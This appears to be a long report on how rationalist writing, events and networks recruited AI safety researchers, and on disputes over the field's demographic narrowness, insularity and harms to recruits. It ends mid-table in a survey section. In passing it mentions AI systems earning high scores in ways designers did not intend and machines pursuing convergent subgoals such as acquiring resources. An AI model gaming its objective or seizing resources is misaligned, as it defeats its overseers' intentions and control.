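# Recruiting AI safety researchers through rationalist communities: who was missing and what the culture cost

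## How rationalist writing came to recruit AI safety researchers

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical part, alignment, deals with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Since about 2009, many people in the field have come to it through the rationalist community, the readers and writers who gather around the online forum LessWrong and related blogs, meetups and group houses. Rationalists try to reason better, and they often worry about AI. In this report, "the rationalist route" means entering AI safety mainly through rationalist writing, events or friends. Others often call it "the pipeline".

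In its early years, AI safety drew researchers through a series of essays, a fan-fiction novel and a house in Santa Clara. This is an unusual way to staff a research field. Most chemists, for example, come from chemistry departments.

### From a mailing list to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and AI researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. Around 2001 he started SL4, a mailing list on future technology. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes the frustrations that followed. Yudkowsky thought that people on the list could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and failed. He then withdrew to work on AI safety himself, but progressed more slowly than he wanted. So he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he believed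 the research required, hoping to build a self-sustaining culture and to find and train new researchers along the way.

That account is the community's own, written years later, but a document from the time supports it. Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed SIAI's staff, who listed "evangelism" among their main activities, meaning getting more people interested in their work as groundwork for a future research team. So recruitment was an early aim of the project rather than a by-product of the essays' popularity.

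The essays began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors from November 2006. Yudkowsky posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster. He says the blog got about 250,000 page views a month during that time. In February 2009 his posts became the initial content of LessWrong, a new site open to other writers, while Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

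Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, are the rationalist community's founding text. Most of them are about human reasoning, including cognitive biases, probability and the ways words mislead, but they also discuss quantum physics and ethics at length. Readers learn to weigh a small chance of a vast loss by multiplying the two, and to distrust the feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. These habits remove two common reasons for dismissing the danger from machines cleverer than people. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, describes a less sober attraction in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan finds in the Sequences an implicit promise, which Brennan says is untrue, that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future.

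Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) reached people whom the essays did not. He published it online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In the novel, Harry studies magic as a scientist would, forming hypotheses, using them to make predictions, and dropping them when the predictions fail. For a long time, the book was the largest source of new LessWrong readers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants for work on the far future, estimated that the book had hundreds of thousands of readers, if not more.

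Meanwhile, the forum's best writers were leaving to start their own blogs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had made his name on LessWrong, began Slate Star Codex around 2013, according to the EA Forum. *Rat Traps* (Han, 2024) lists Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among others who did the same. These blogs covered politics, medicine and social status, so a reader could come for one of those topics and encounter the argument about AI much later. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) records a steady decline in LessWrong itself in 2015 and 2016, after which a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site and relaunched it in 2017 with its first full-time developers.

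### From readers to colleagues

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects for SIAI. Later that year, the institute began to take visiting fellows on a rolling basis. It offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no stipend. The fellows' work included decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, the LessWrong wiki and "good LW posts", so some early recruits were soon writing for potential later recruits.

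The blog xuenay carries an interview with one of these fellows, Mike Blume, that describes how he was recruited. Blume became one of the more highly ranked authors on LessWrong. Anna Salamon of SIAI proposed a meetup when she was passing through Santa Barbara, where he was a graduate student in physics. The next day she argued to him that, with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions for certain. (One thousandth of a world population of just under seven billion is nearly seven million.) He asked the physics office for a leave of absence, went to Santa Clara for the summer, and stayed on.

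Brennan calls Benton House in Santa Clara the first rationalist group house. The LessWrong post *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* suggests that the house's fellowship programme was moving to Berkeley by around the end of 2010. Berkeley has been the community's centre since. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI (2016) described itself as a non-profit doing basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI.

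The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, taught reasoning techniques at in-person workshops. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people tackling existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and on AI safety in particular. It wanted to reach graduate students and researchers in machine learning, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks". A former workshop participant replied that they had come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, since they doubted much of what MIRI believed about AI. People like this were interested in reasoning first, and any interest in AI came later.

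Summer camps reached even younger people. SPARC introduced mathematically gifted teenagers to similar material and gave out books such as HPMOR. In 2019 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 to give the novel to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads, one of them the European contest for girls. He argued that olympiads select strongly for IQ, that contestants had not yet chosen a university or a career, and that a substantial number of "top people in our community", including some of the grantmakers, had entered through the book. Since December 2022, supporters in Russia have sent it to olympiad winners who ask for it, according to a discussion under *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*. An olympiad medallist objected there that medallists were not such a useful audience, and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment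 researchers.

### Why the route ran through writing

Before about 2015, a student who took these risks seriously had almost nowhere to apply. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the main academic exception. SIAI told Karnofsky in 2011 that it spent around $500,000 a year in total and paid full-time staff between $36,000 and $80,000. He accepted many of its premises but declined to endorse it, partly because the experts best placed to judge its arguments mostly seemed to ignore them. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts spending across the field at $1.75 million in 2014, enough for seventeen people at $100,000 each.

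Writing essays required no department or accreditation and hardly any money, and people could read them as easily in Helsinki as in Palo Alto. Established scientists spoke up only later. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, dates the computer scientist Stuart Russell's first public warnings to 2013. Russell, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark published a joint article in April 2014, a few months before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2016 as the year when institutions became involved. The foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley, and OpenAI's safety work accelerated. In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed problems that machine-learning researchers could work on with the tools they already had. One of these problems was that systems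 can earn a high score in ways their designers did not want.

The lack of jobs in AI safety explains why the field began recruiting through rationalist writing, but it does much less to explain why this continued once there were salaries and university posts.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and the profession

The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a definition of EA by the philosopher William MacAskill that covers both a research field and a social movement. The description of Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, the book edition of the Sequences, calls it an introduction to formative ideas behind MIRI, CFAR and "substantial parts" of EA. Outsiders often conflate the two communities, but much of EA concerns poverty, global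 health and farm animals, and someone can be an effective altruist without ever having read LessWrong.

The rationalist and effective altruist (EA) communities overlapped, but some people came to them separately. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future how they had first encountered such ideas. Thirteen of 217 described finding two clusters of ideas independently, often rationality and EA, and connecting them only later. The survey had no question about this, and its author guessed that the true share was much higher. *Read the Sequences*, an essay for effective altruists, complains that newcomers from university groups sometimes dismiss the rationalist material as weird or unimportant.

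A person can work in AI safety without belonging to the rationalist or EA communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's founding ideas to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and its later development largely to EA. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that by 2022 the field had about 400 full-time equivalent workers, 300 of them in technical research. It is harder to estimate how many of them came through the rationalist community.

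### The steps, and who falls out at each

The route went roughly from reading to commenting, attending events, moving to Berkeley, and getting a grant or a job. Many people skipped a step or took the steps in a different order.

Reading the Sequences required free time and fluent English. They run to hundreds of thousands of words, and Yudkowsky warned that the posts depend heavily on one another. Open Philanthropy's respondents had first met EA or neighbouring ideas at a median age of 20, and 27 per cent of them at 18 or younger, ages when many people have few dependants and some free time. But people could join the community without reading all the posts. In LessWrong's *2012 Survey Results*, only about a quarter of respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences, and 8 per cent had not known that they existed.

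Commenting on LessWrong took nerve and a taste for mathematics and argument. Nearly half of the survey respondents in 2012 only read the site, and fewer than a quarter had ever written a post. Han describes comment threads with typeset equations and a prose "that has already internalized its audience". One commenter on CFAR's 2016 announcement thought LessWrong users had often been hard on posts they judged bad, which made it even more frightening to post a new idea.

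Others ruled themselves out before anyone had assessed them. In its call for fellows, SIAI said it knew of brilliant, capable people who had never got in touch because they feared they were not good enough. Several readers replied that they had been put off by an old document in which Yudkowsky described how exceptional his programmers would have to be. The institute did try to recruit more widely. Its list of desirable traits included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", but also management, law, social skills and "cognitive diversity", which it explained as any useful difference from the typical LessWrong reader. The organisers evidently knew in 2009 that their readers were much alike.

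Attending and moving cost money. CFAR relied on workshop fees for part of its budget. Fellows in Santa Clara received free food and lodging but no wage, and one participant from Sweden used five weeks of holiday from a programming job to attend. Anyone from abroad who wanted to stay also needed a visa and had to pay rent in one of the most expensive regions of the United States.

Finally, recruits usually needed acquaintances who would vouch for them. In 2019, explaining a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, a researcher already in the network, the Long-Term Future Fund's manager wrote that an equally skilled outsider would need "a few years" to understand the community and show that they could be trusted. Alex Turner, a doctoral student who had posted reviews of mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, also got $30,000. The manager doubted Turner's line of research and said that he would probably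 not have backed it without endorsements from researchers he trusted. The same manager did fund the olympiad books without knowing the applicant. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that also found the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. Newer entrants have more formal ways in, above all MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

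Small disadvantages compound when people must pass several filters in a row. Suppose members of one group are 80 per cent as likely as everyone else to pass each of five steps. They are then only about a third as likely to pass all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), although no single step looks very unfair. These numbers are invented, but they show how a field could grow lopsided without anyone intending it. But a doctorate also requires extensive reading in English, money, visas and letters of reference, so anyone who blames the rationalist route for an imbalance has to show that its filters were narrower than the ordinary academic ones.

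### The costs in dispute

Critics say that the field recruited too few women, too few people from outside a handful of countries, and people from too few disciplines. They also object to how recruits fared in communities with a record of insularity and, in some groups, abuse. Defenders reply that critics overstate these problems, that the problems have other causes, or that a field with no institutions had to start with whoever turned up.

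*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites scholars who argue that the field's ties to rationalism and EA made it ideologically homogeneous and excluded outside voices. It adds that, because of a technology-centred outlook, research gave little attention to AI's wider social effects. It also reports that the field has since broadened to include technical work on AI governance and the safety of whole systems. If the critics are right, some questions went unasked before then, and no list of publications will show that loss directly.

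## The main views on what this recruitment cost

Most people who argue about the rationalist route take one of four views. Critics say it narrowed AI safety and harmed some of the people who came through it. Defenders say its benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A third group accepts that the field is lopsided but blames computer science, mathematics and the Bay Area. A fourth thinks the field no longer depends on the route, so the critics are describing the 2010s. Several of the writers below hold parts of more than one view.

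### The route narrowed and harmed the field

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people who worried about AI catastrophe and who seemed to her tightly knit but some way from the mainstream. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into their causes, she and four colleagues at Princeton set out to study them. Their ethnography, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), opens with an imaginary computer science student whose big decisions are mostly informed by one community. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the forums' safety papers in their spare time.

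Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

Critics use accounts like this to argue that recruits came from a small range of backgrounds, read the same books, used the same forums, and got money and jobs from people who had done the same. In their view, such a group will notice the problems its members already care about, and few members will be well placed to object. They add that AI companies and governments now listen to the group, so everyone else has to live with whatever it missed.

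In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described people's first steps into the field. Most of the people her team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They started with blogs and moved on to a short list of books: *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Ahmed thinks the field is much less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests.

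*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) summarises Lazar and Nelson (2023) as arguing that AI safety is a demographic monoculture and therefore lacks both legitimacy and intellectual breadth. These two complaints need different evidence. The complaint about breadth concerns what researchers notice, and better research would answer it. A narrow group could do excellent research and still lack legitimacy, which concerns who gets to decide which risks matter.

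Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination, often make the argument about legitimacy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) sets out their case. Alignment researchers describe their priorities as impartial and concerned with humanity in general, but most of them are highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and AI ethics researchers suspect that the priorities reflect this. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, extends the criticism to AI companies. According to the paper, the field's idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, and the developers designed these frameworks internally, without consulting the communities affected.

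Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a more sweeping charge by asking why anyone is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their 2024 paper on the question. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism (the project of remaking the human species through technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper links the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement by way of transhumanism.

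Torres connected this to recruitment in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said that AI safety and the leading AI companies came out of the same movement, and that its vision of the future was "crafted almost entirely by white men at elite universities" and in Silicon Valley. Torres finds almost nothing in the movement's literature about what the future should look like to indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that published both papers, described a well-funded "funnel" that draws scientists and policy people into one ideology and leaves less room for others.

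This argument is about the ideology's origins, which are limited as evidence. A belief with ugly origins can still be true, and people can hold it without knowing where it came from. Torres accepts the second point, acknowledging that many staff at these companies reject the ideology or have never noticed it, and has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of it. Origins in eugenics also wouldn't show how many women applied for jobs in AI safety, or why some of them left.

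The critics also may not always be criticising the rationalist route. Ahmed and colleagues name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the field's foundations, and much of their concern is about money, which came largely from effective altruists. Han, a sympathetic reader of rationalist blogs, also complains of a "monoculture of intellectual sources", but the books he lists, such as *Seeing Like a State*, *The Power Broker* and a manual of improvised theatre, include none of the three Ahmed named. Han and Ahmed seem to be describing neighbouring groups that read different books. Evidence that effective altruist funding narrowed the field would therefore not show that LessWrong narrowed it too.

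Some of the critics are former members. Torres spent ten years in the movement and worked largely on AI safety. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She later told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Former members can report things that an outside researcher would struggle to see, such as the consequences of disagreeing. But they are a self-selected group, since contented people seldom write such accounts.

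Critics propose different remedies. Ahmed wants disclosure. She and colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to EA, and she compares this unfavourably with the disclosures people expect when the tobacco industry funds research. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules, such as publishing research materials, that would let outsiders check a close-knit group's claims. These rules would leave the group as it is, so they make sense only if the main harm was poor checking. They would not address complaints about who was recruited.

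The critics concede a fair amount to the other side. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. A friend who had moved between believers and sceptics told her that things could get "really weird really soon" and that not all of the community's work should be discarded, and Ahmed agreed. On LessWrong, a link to her paper drew three comments. The longest complained about the size of the paragraphs, and none addressed the paper's argument.

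### The costs were worth paying

Defenders argue that if the rationalists had not worried about advanced AI in 2009, hardly anyone would have. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is mostly critical but supports them on this point. In it, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The article also describes the field's tight social network as unsurprising, given that its members worked almost alone for close to a decade.

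The second premise is that someone who spends their twenties on a danger that professors laugh at has to care little about looking foolish, and is likely to be odd in other ways too. The journalist Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, gives the example of Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the late 1930s, when the scientific establishment thought nobody could send a rocket into space, Parsons was testing rockets in the desert near Pasadena. He was also taking a lot of drugs, and he later performed magical rituals with L. Ron Hubbard, the future founder of Scientology. Leslie thinks that innovators and cranks both need to be impervious to ridicule. He adds that most innovators are not cranks, so the example shows that one person can be both but not how common that is.

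In February 2021 the New York Times ran an article about Scott Alexander. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist friendly to the community, understood its thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, and in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) he called this completely correct. He argued that if you teach people to think for themselves, some will think bad things, but "many of us judge the benefit worth the risk". Brennan, who has written about the worst rationalist groups, likewise holds that anyone who wants better results than normal people get has to do something normal people don't, and that this is often risky.

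Some defenders go further and say that this route found better people than the alternatives would have. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which carried almost no prestige, did much better than prestige-based recruiting at attracting people who could think clearly about alignment. It also credits the community with an unusual ability to build on certain ideas. One example is Steve Omohundro's paper on "convergent instrumental goals", the subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would help a machine with almost any final aim. The retrospective concedes that the paper's results are neither powerful nor surprising, but maintains that no other community could reliably produce such analyses or develop them further.

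A more modest defence is that working with people you know saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applied, he thought, "Well, now I have to vet you." A project with two staff and a six-month grant may not have time for that. This explains why small groups hire their friends, but any old boys' network could give the same explanation.

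Scott Alexander offered a different kind of defence in Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), arguing that critics keep accusing rationalists of faults that rationalists had already found in themselves. The skulls are those of earlier movements that tried to remake thinking. He compared the critics to strangers who tell economists that people are not always selfish, as though no economist had thought of it. To the charge that rationalists think themselves perfectly rational and despise expertise, he replied that many of them keep public lists of their mistakes and invite anonymous criticism, and that about a fifth of those over 30 in the latest survey had doctorates.

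The first reader to comment, Ashley Yakeley, objected that Alexander had attacked a straw man. The writer Will Wilkinson, whom Alexander had linked to, was making a different criticism, that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander said he had answered Wilkinson elsewhere and that people really did make the cruder criticisms. Another reader, nelshoy, who took Alexander's side, distinguished between "stuff rationalists do" and what most of them have discussed and are aware of. This distinction does not help Alexander's side, because a community can discuss a fault for years and still have it. The essay is about how rationalists think and does not mention women, nationality or abuse, so it answers only the critics' charges of arrogance or ignorance.

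The defenders' argument doesn't show that each harm was necessary, even if early work on AI safety was worth more than all the harm that came with it. A workshop could have taught the same material with a better complaints procedure. To show that the harm was necessary, a defender has to show that the habits that produced the research also produced the harm, so that nobody could have had one without the other. Indifference to ridicule could plausibly have produced both, but it is much harder to believe that the research depended on a shortage of women.

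The people who were harmed were not the ones weighing that harm against the benefits. When Aaronson writes "many of us", he means people who stayed friendly to the community. Someone who left Berkeley in a bad state might judge the tradeoff differently. Several of Brennan's interviewees also thought that weighing personal harm against the fate of the world was one of the riskier habits in the groups that went wrong.

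The benefit may also have been smaller than defenders suppose, or even negative. Torres told Hendrix that Yudkowsky was integral to getting DeepMind and OpenAI started, and that the people now warning of doom are largely responsible for the race to build AGI. *What just happened?*, an insider's retrospective, makes a similar claim. It says the alignment community planned to make safety research advance faster than AI's abilities but mostly did the opposite, while some of its members gained a lot of power. The retrospective deplores much of what came of the recruitment, even though it praises the recruits.

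Commenters on the retrospective disagreed about what was to blame. One thought that advancing AI was much easier than making it safe, and that anybody who drew attention to AGI would have set some people racing to build it. If so, there may have been no better plan, and therefore no mistake. Another, Wei Dai, blamed poor strategy and philosophy, and recalled that MIRI had for years intended to build a self-improving AI with a small team and "potentially just 1 philosopher". The retrospective's author doubted that this was still the plan in 2016.

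Defenders concede that the culture had real drawbacks. Alexander admits that the early Overcoming Bias and LessWrong had many of the faults critics describe, and expects that in thirty years people will rightly criticise rationalists for horrendous mistakes. He insists that these are at least new mistakes, and hopes that constant self-checking will make them slightly fewer. This self-examination has continued. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spent almost a year asking people in the field, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, and asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. Interviews with people in the field leave out those who gave up on it.

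### The imbalances came from the pool

On this view, critics are roughly right about who is missing from AI safety but wrong to blame rationalist communities. AI safety recruits from computer science and mathematics, mostly in a few cities. Those fields were short of women, and of people from most of the world, long before rationalist blogs existed. A field that recruited from them with perfect fairness would look much as AI safety does.

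A little algebra makes the claim precise. Let *p* be the share of women in the pool that a field recruits from, and let *r* be how likely a woman in the pool is to end up in the field, compared with a man. If *r* is 0.5, she is half as likely. The share of women among recruits is then

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) quotes a figure from the organisation Interface that women make up around 22 per cent of the AI field. If *p* is 0.22 and women face no disadvantage (*r* = 1), 22 per cent of recruits are women. If *r* is 0.8, the share falls to about 18 per cent. The five hypothetical filters in the previous section, which together give an *r* of about a third, would reduce it to between 8 and 9 per cent. People who blame the pool think *r* is close to 1, while critics of the rationalist route think it is well below 1.

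The same reasoning applies to countries and languages. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as a whole as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, and says people develop the technology in just a handful of countries. Ahmed's list of the subjects her team noticed, headed by computer science and engineering, fits this view about as well as it fits her own.

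Some of the social and professional habits criticised in AI safety are also common elsewhere. Transformer's article complains that AI safety researchers live with, work with and date one another, but it also points out that academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one town. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now put papers online before peer review. Brennan notes that Bay Area groups with no connection to rationalism have long examined their members' minds intensely. If so, what happened in Berkeley may reflect local culture as well as rationalism.

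The share of women in the recruitment pool, *p*, depends on how the pool is defined. AI researchers are one possible pool, but mathematics olympiad contestants, philosophy graduates or policy analysts would give other values. People in the community chose to look for recruits at olympiads and among people who enjoyed arguing about probability online. If that choice lowered *p*, the recruitment route caused the imbalance, even if everyone treated each applicant fairly afterwards. SIAI's 2009 call for fellows shows that the early organisers could imagine a wider pool.

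This view is also a weaker defence of the field than it may appear. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists the demographics of AI research as a problem and cites researchers who think the AI community is likely to neglect many of the difficulties that AI causes in India and other non-Western places. If AI safety inherited its narrow demographics, it also inherited the blind spots that come with them. The remedy would be different, however, if the shortage begins in secondary school. Reforming the manners of LessWrong would then help very little, whereas hiring from law, public health or political science might help quickly.

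People who blame the pool therefore agree with critics that the imbalances exist and may matter, and with defenders that technical work on AI needs technical people. Unlike both, they think rationalism had little to do with the imbalances. Their case is weaker on the abuse, because a region's culture may explain why certain ideas were circulating, but the organisations concerned still chose whom to trust and believe.

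### The field has outgrown the route

The last view is mostly about how the field changed over time. In 2010, someone who wanted to work on AI safety had to find a small group of bloggers. In 2025, when Transformer published its article on insularity, Saphra called the subject a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, the mentoring fellowship, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Most of those applicants had ways to hear about AI other than through rationalist writing.

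Even Ahmed gives evidence for this. Effective altruists used to justify working on AI safety partly because it was neglected, and she points out that it no longer is. She has also found that later arrivals come for different reasons from the first ones. Many told her that they liked the community without accepting all its ideas. Her account of a close-knit group might describe the field of 2016 better than the field she was studying by 2024.

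If this is right, the critics may have been correct about past recruitment but still have little useful advice, because a university that wanted to start an alignment group today could ignore LessWrong altogether.

People have long said that the bad period is over. In the comments on Alexander's 2017 essay, Ilya Shpitser, a critic, wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to be a pope and that the community wanted to let him. A reader replied that this would have been much more accurate around 2010 to 2012. Shpitser asked, "Which part changed? When? Why?" Anyone who now says the criticism applies only to the 2010s should be able to answer those questions.

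A harder objection is that early recruits may keep their influence after newcomers outnumber them. The people who joined in 2010 are now directors, mentors and grantmakers. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors close to EA pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers, including MATS. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The article's criticism of Coefficient is a little more persuasive because Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, even people who work on alignment for a living must first earn the trust of existing members, and the site suggests that they do so by posting on LessWrong.

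One way to measure how far the field has moved beyond rationalist communities is to look at where this year's entrants came from. Another is to look at who selected, taught and funded them. The results may differ, because a programme can receive thousands of applications from strangers and still choose the ones who resemble its mentors.

Critics have continued to raise the issue. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, calls the AI safety community dynamic but insular. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer, which also ran the article on insularity, calls in its title for more ordinary people. Critics can repeat an old charge out of habit, so the dates of these pieces are weak evidence that the charge still holds, but they do show that the field's change of character has not been obvious to everyone.

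Those who think the field has moved on usually agree with the critics about the past, since their view assumes there were problems to outgrow. They also have reason to credit the defenders, because bloggers kept the subject going until universities and institutes took it up. It is harder for them to set aside the people who left, because a hundred good applicants in 2026 would not bring back someone who gave up on AI safety in 2017 after being badly treated.

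### Where the views part

Five disputed questions lie behind these views.

Critics' and defenders' arguments both depend on the rationalist route having supplied many researchers, because a route that supplied few would deserve neither much blame nor much credit. The view that the field has outgrown the route depends on its share of researchers having fallen. These researchers are hard to count, since a person may read the Harry Potter novel at 15, forget about it, and join a university laboratory at 25. Who they were also matters, because ten early recruits who founded organisations may have shaped the field more than several hundred later ones.

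The rationalist route could have been large without being narrower than the others, so its size doesn't show that it caused the imbalances. Comparing AI safety with machine learning helps, but the two fields differ in subject as well as in how they recruit. It would be more informative to compare people within AI safety who came through rationalist writing with those who came some other way. Equal proportions of women in the two groups would suggest that the main cause was the pool of candidates, while a much lower proportion in the first group would support the critics.

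People disagree less about whether abuse happened than about how often. They lack a base rate, the frequency of such harm in comparable populations. A dozen terrible accounts would suggest a much higher rate in a community of five hundred than in one of fifty thousand, and nobody agrees on where the rationalist community ends. It could include everyone who reads LessWrong or only the residents of certain houses in Berkeley. The choice of comparison group is just as open, and other Bay Area subcultures, young religious movements, start-ups and doctoral programmes would all give different standards.

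A field can become lopsided because of who enters it (selection) or who leaves it (attrition), and a final headcount doesn't show which happened. The distinction matters because it would be a mistake to blame the recruitment pool if women joined in reasonable numbers and then left, and reforms meant to keep women would not address the problem if they never came. Harm within a community could contribute to both, by driving members away and, as stories about it spread, deterring people who are still deciding whether to join. But people also leave fields for money, family and boredom, and those who leave are the hardest to survey.

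The effect on the research is the hardest one to establish and perhaps the most important. Critics who care about legitimacy would object to a narrow field even if its work were faultless, but other critics have to say what a different set of people would have found, or found sooner. Defenders reply that in 2010 the choice was between these researchers and almost none. Nobody can rerun the 2010s with other recruits, so the evidence has to come from the questions the field took up late, the existing work it overlooked, and what newcomers from other disciplines changed.

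## How many researchers came through rationalist writing

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers as a whole about how they came to the field. The closest evidence comes from two surveys that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran to find out which of the recruitment efforts it funded were working. In 2023, at most 19 per cent of respondents named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, Scott Alexander's writing or the organisation that runs LessWrong among the four biggest influences on their careers, while 25 per cent named university groups. Rationalist writing had recruited or steered a sizeable minority of the people this funder knew. The share was probably higher among the field's founders, and it has probably been falling.

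### First contact, in 2020

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people suggested by its advisers to take its first survey, and 217 did. Many of these people worked on advanced AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building up the EA and rationalist communities. The organisers offered respondents $200 each and guessed that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the questions.

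Open Philanthropy asked survey respondents for short "origin stories". Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, sorted them by where each person first encountered EA or a related set of ideas, usually rationalism or Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. The median year of first contact was 2015, and the median age was 20. The most common source was someone the respondent knew. In 79 of the 217 cases (36 per cent), another person played some part in the first contact, even if they only recommended a book.

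Whether a first contact is attributed to a friend or a book depends partly on the counting rule. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Under that rule, personal contacts accounted for only about 26 per cent of first contacts. LessWrong and HPMOR came up somewhat more often than in the EA Survey, a larger questionnaire for the whole effective altruism movement. School and university classes had introduced only about 4 per cent of respondents to the ideas, and Slate Star Codex came up even less often.

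The foundation also asked people what had most increased the good they expected to do, since they could have heard of an idea years before it changed their plans. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists Yudkowsky's works among seven influences that did well on several measures. The others included Bostrom's works, local and university EA groups, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. LessWrong and CFAR did as well on some measures but much worse on others.

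The ranking of influences depended heavily on how the survey asked about them. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, books and forums, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves, naming one top influence early in the survey and then passing over it for another once they saw the list. The unprompted answers are therefore probably the safer guide, although people who know that an EA funder is asking will tend to think of EA.

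Ten of the 34 items were rationalist or close to it. On average, these drew negative reactions more often than the rest, even where their overall effect was strong. Those reactions came from people who had stayed, since, as Rose points out, anyone wholly repelled by these ideas or communities would not have been among the respondents.

### The ceiling in 2023

Three years later the funder surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, people in technical and policy organisations, and some at the start of their careers. Each listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career. They could name anything, and answers included partners and "inherent curiosity". These are some of the answers:

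| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
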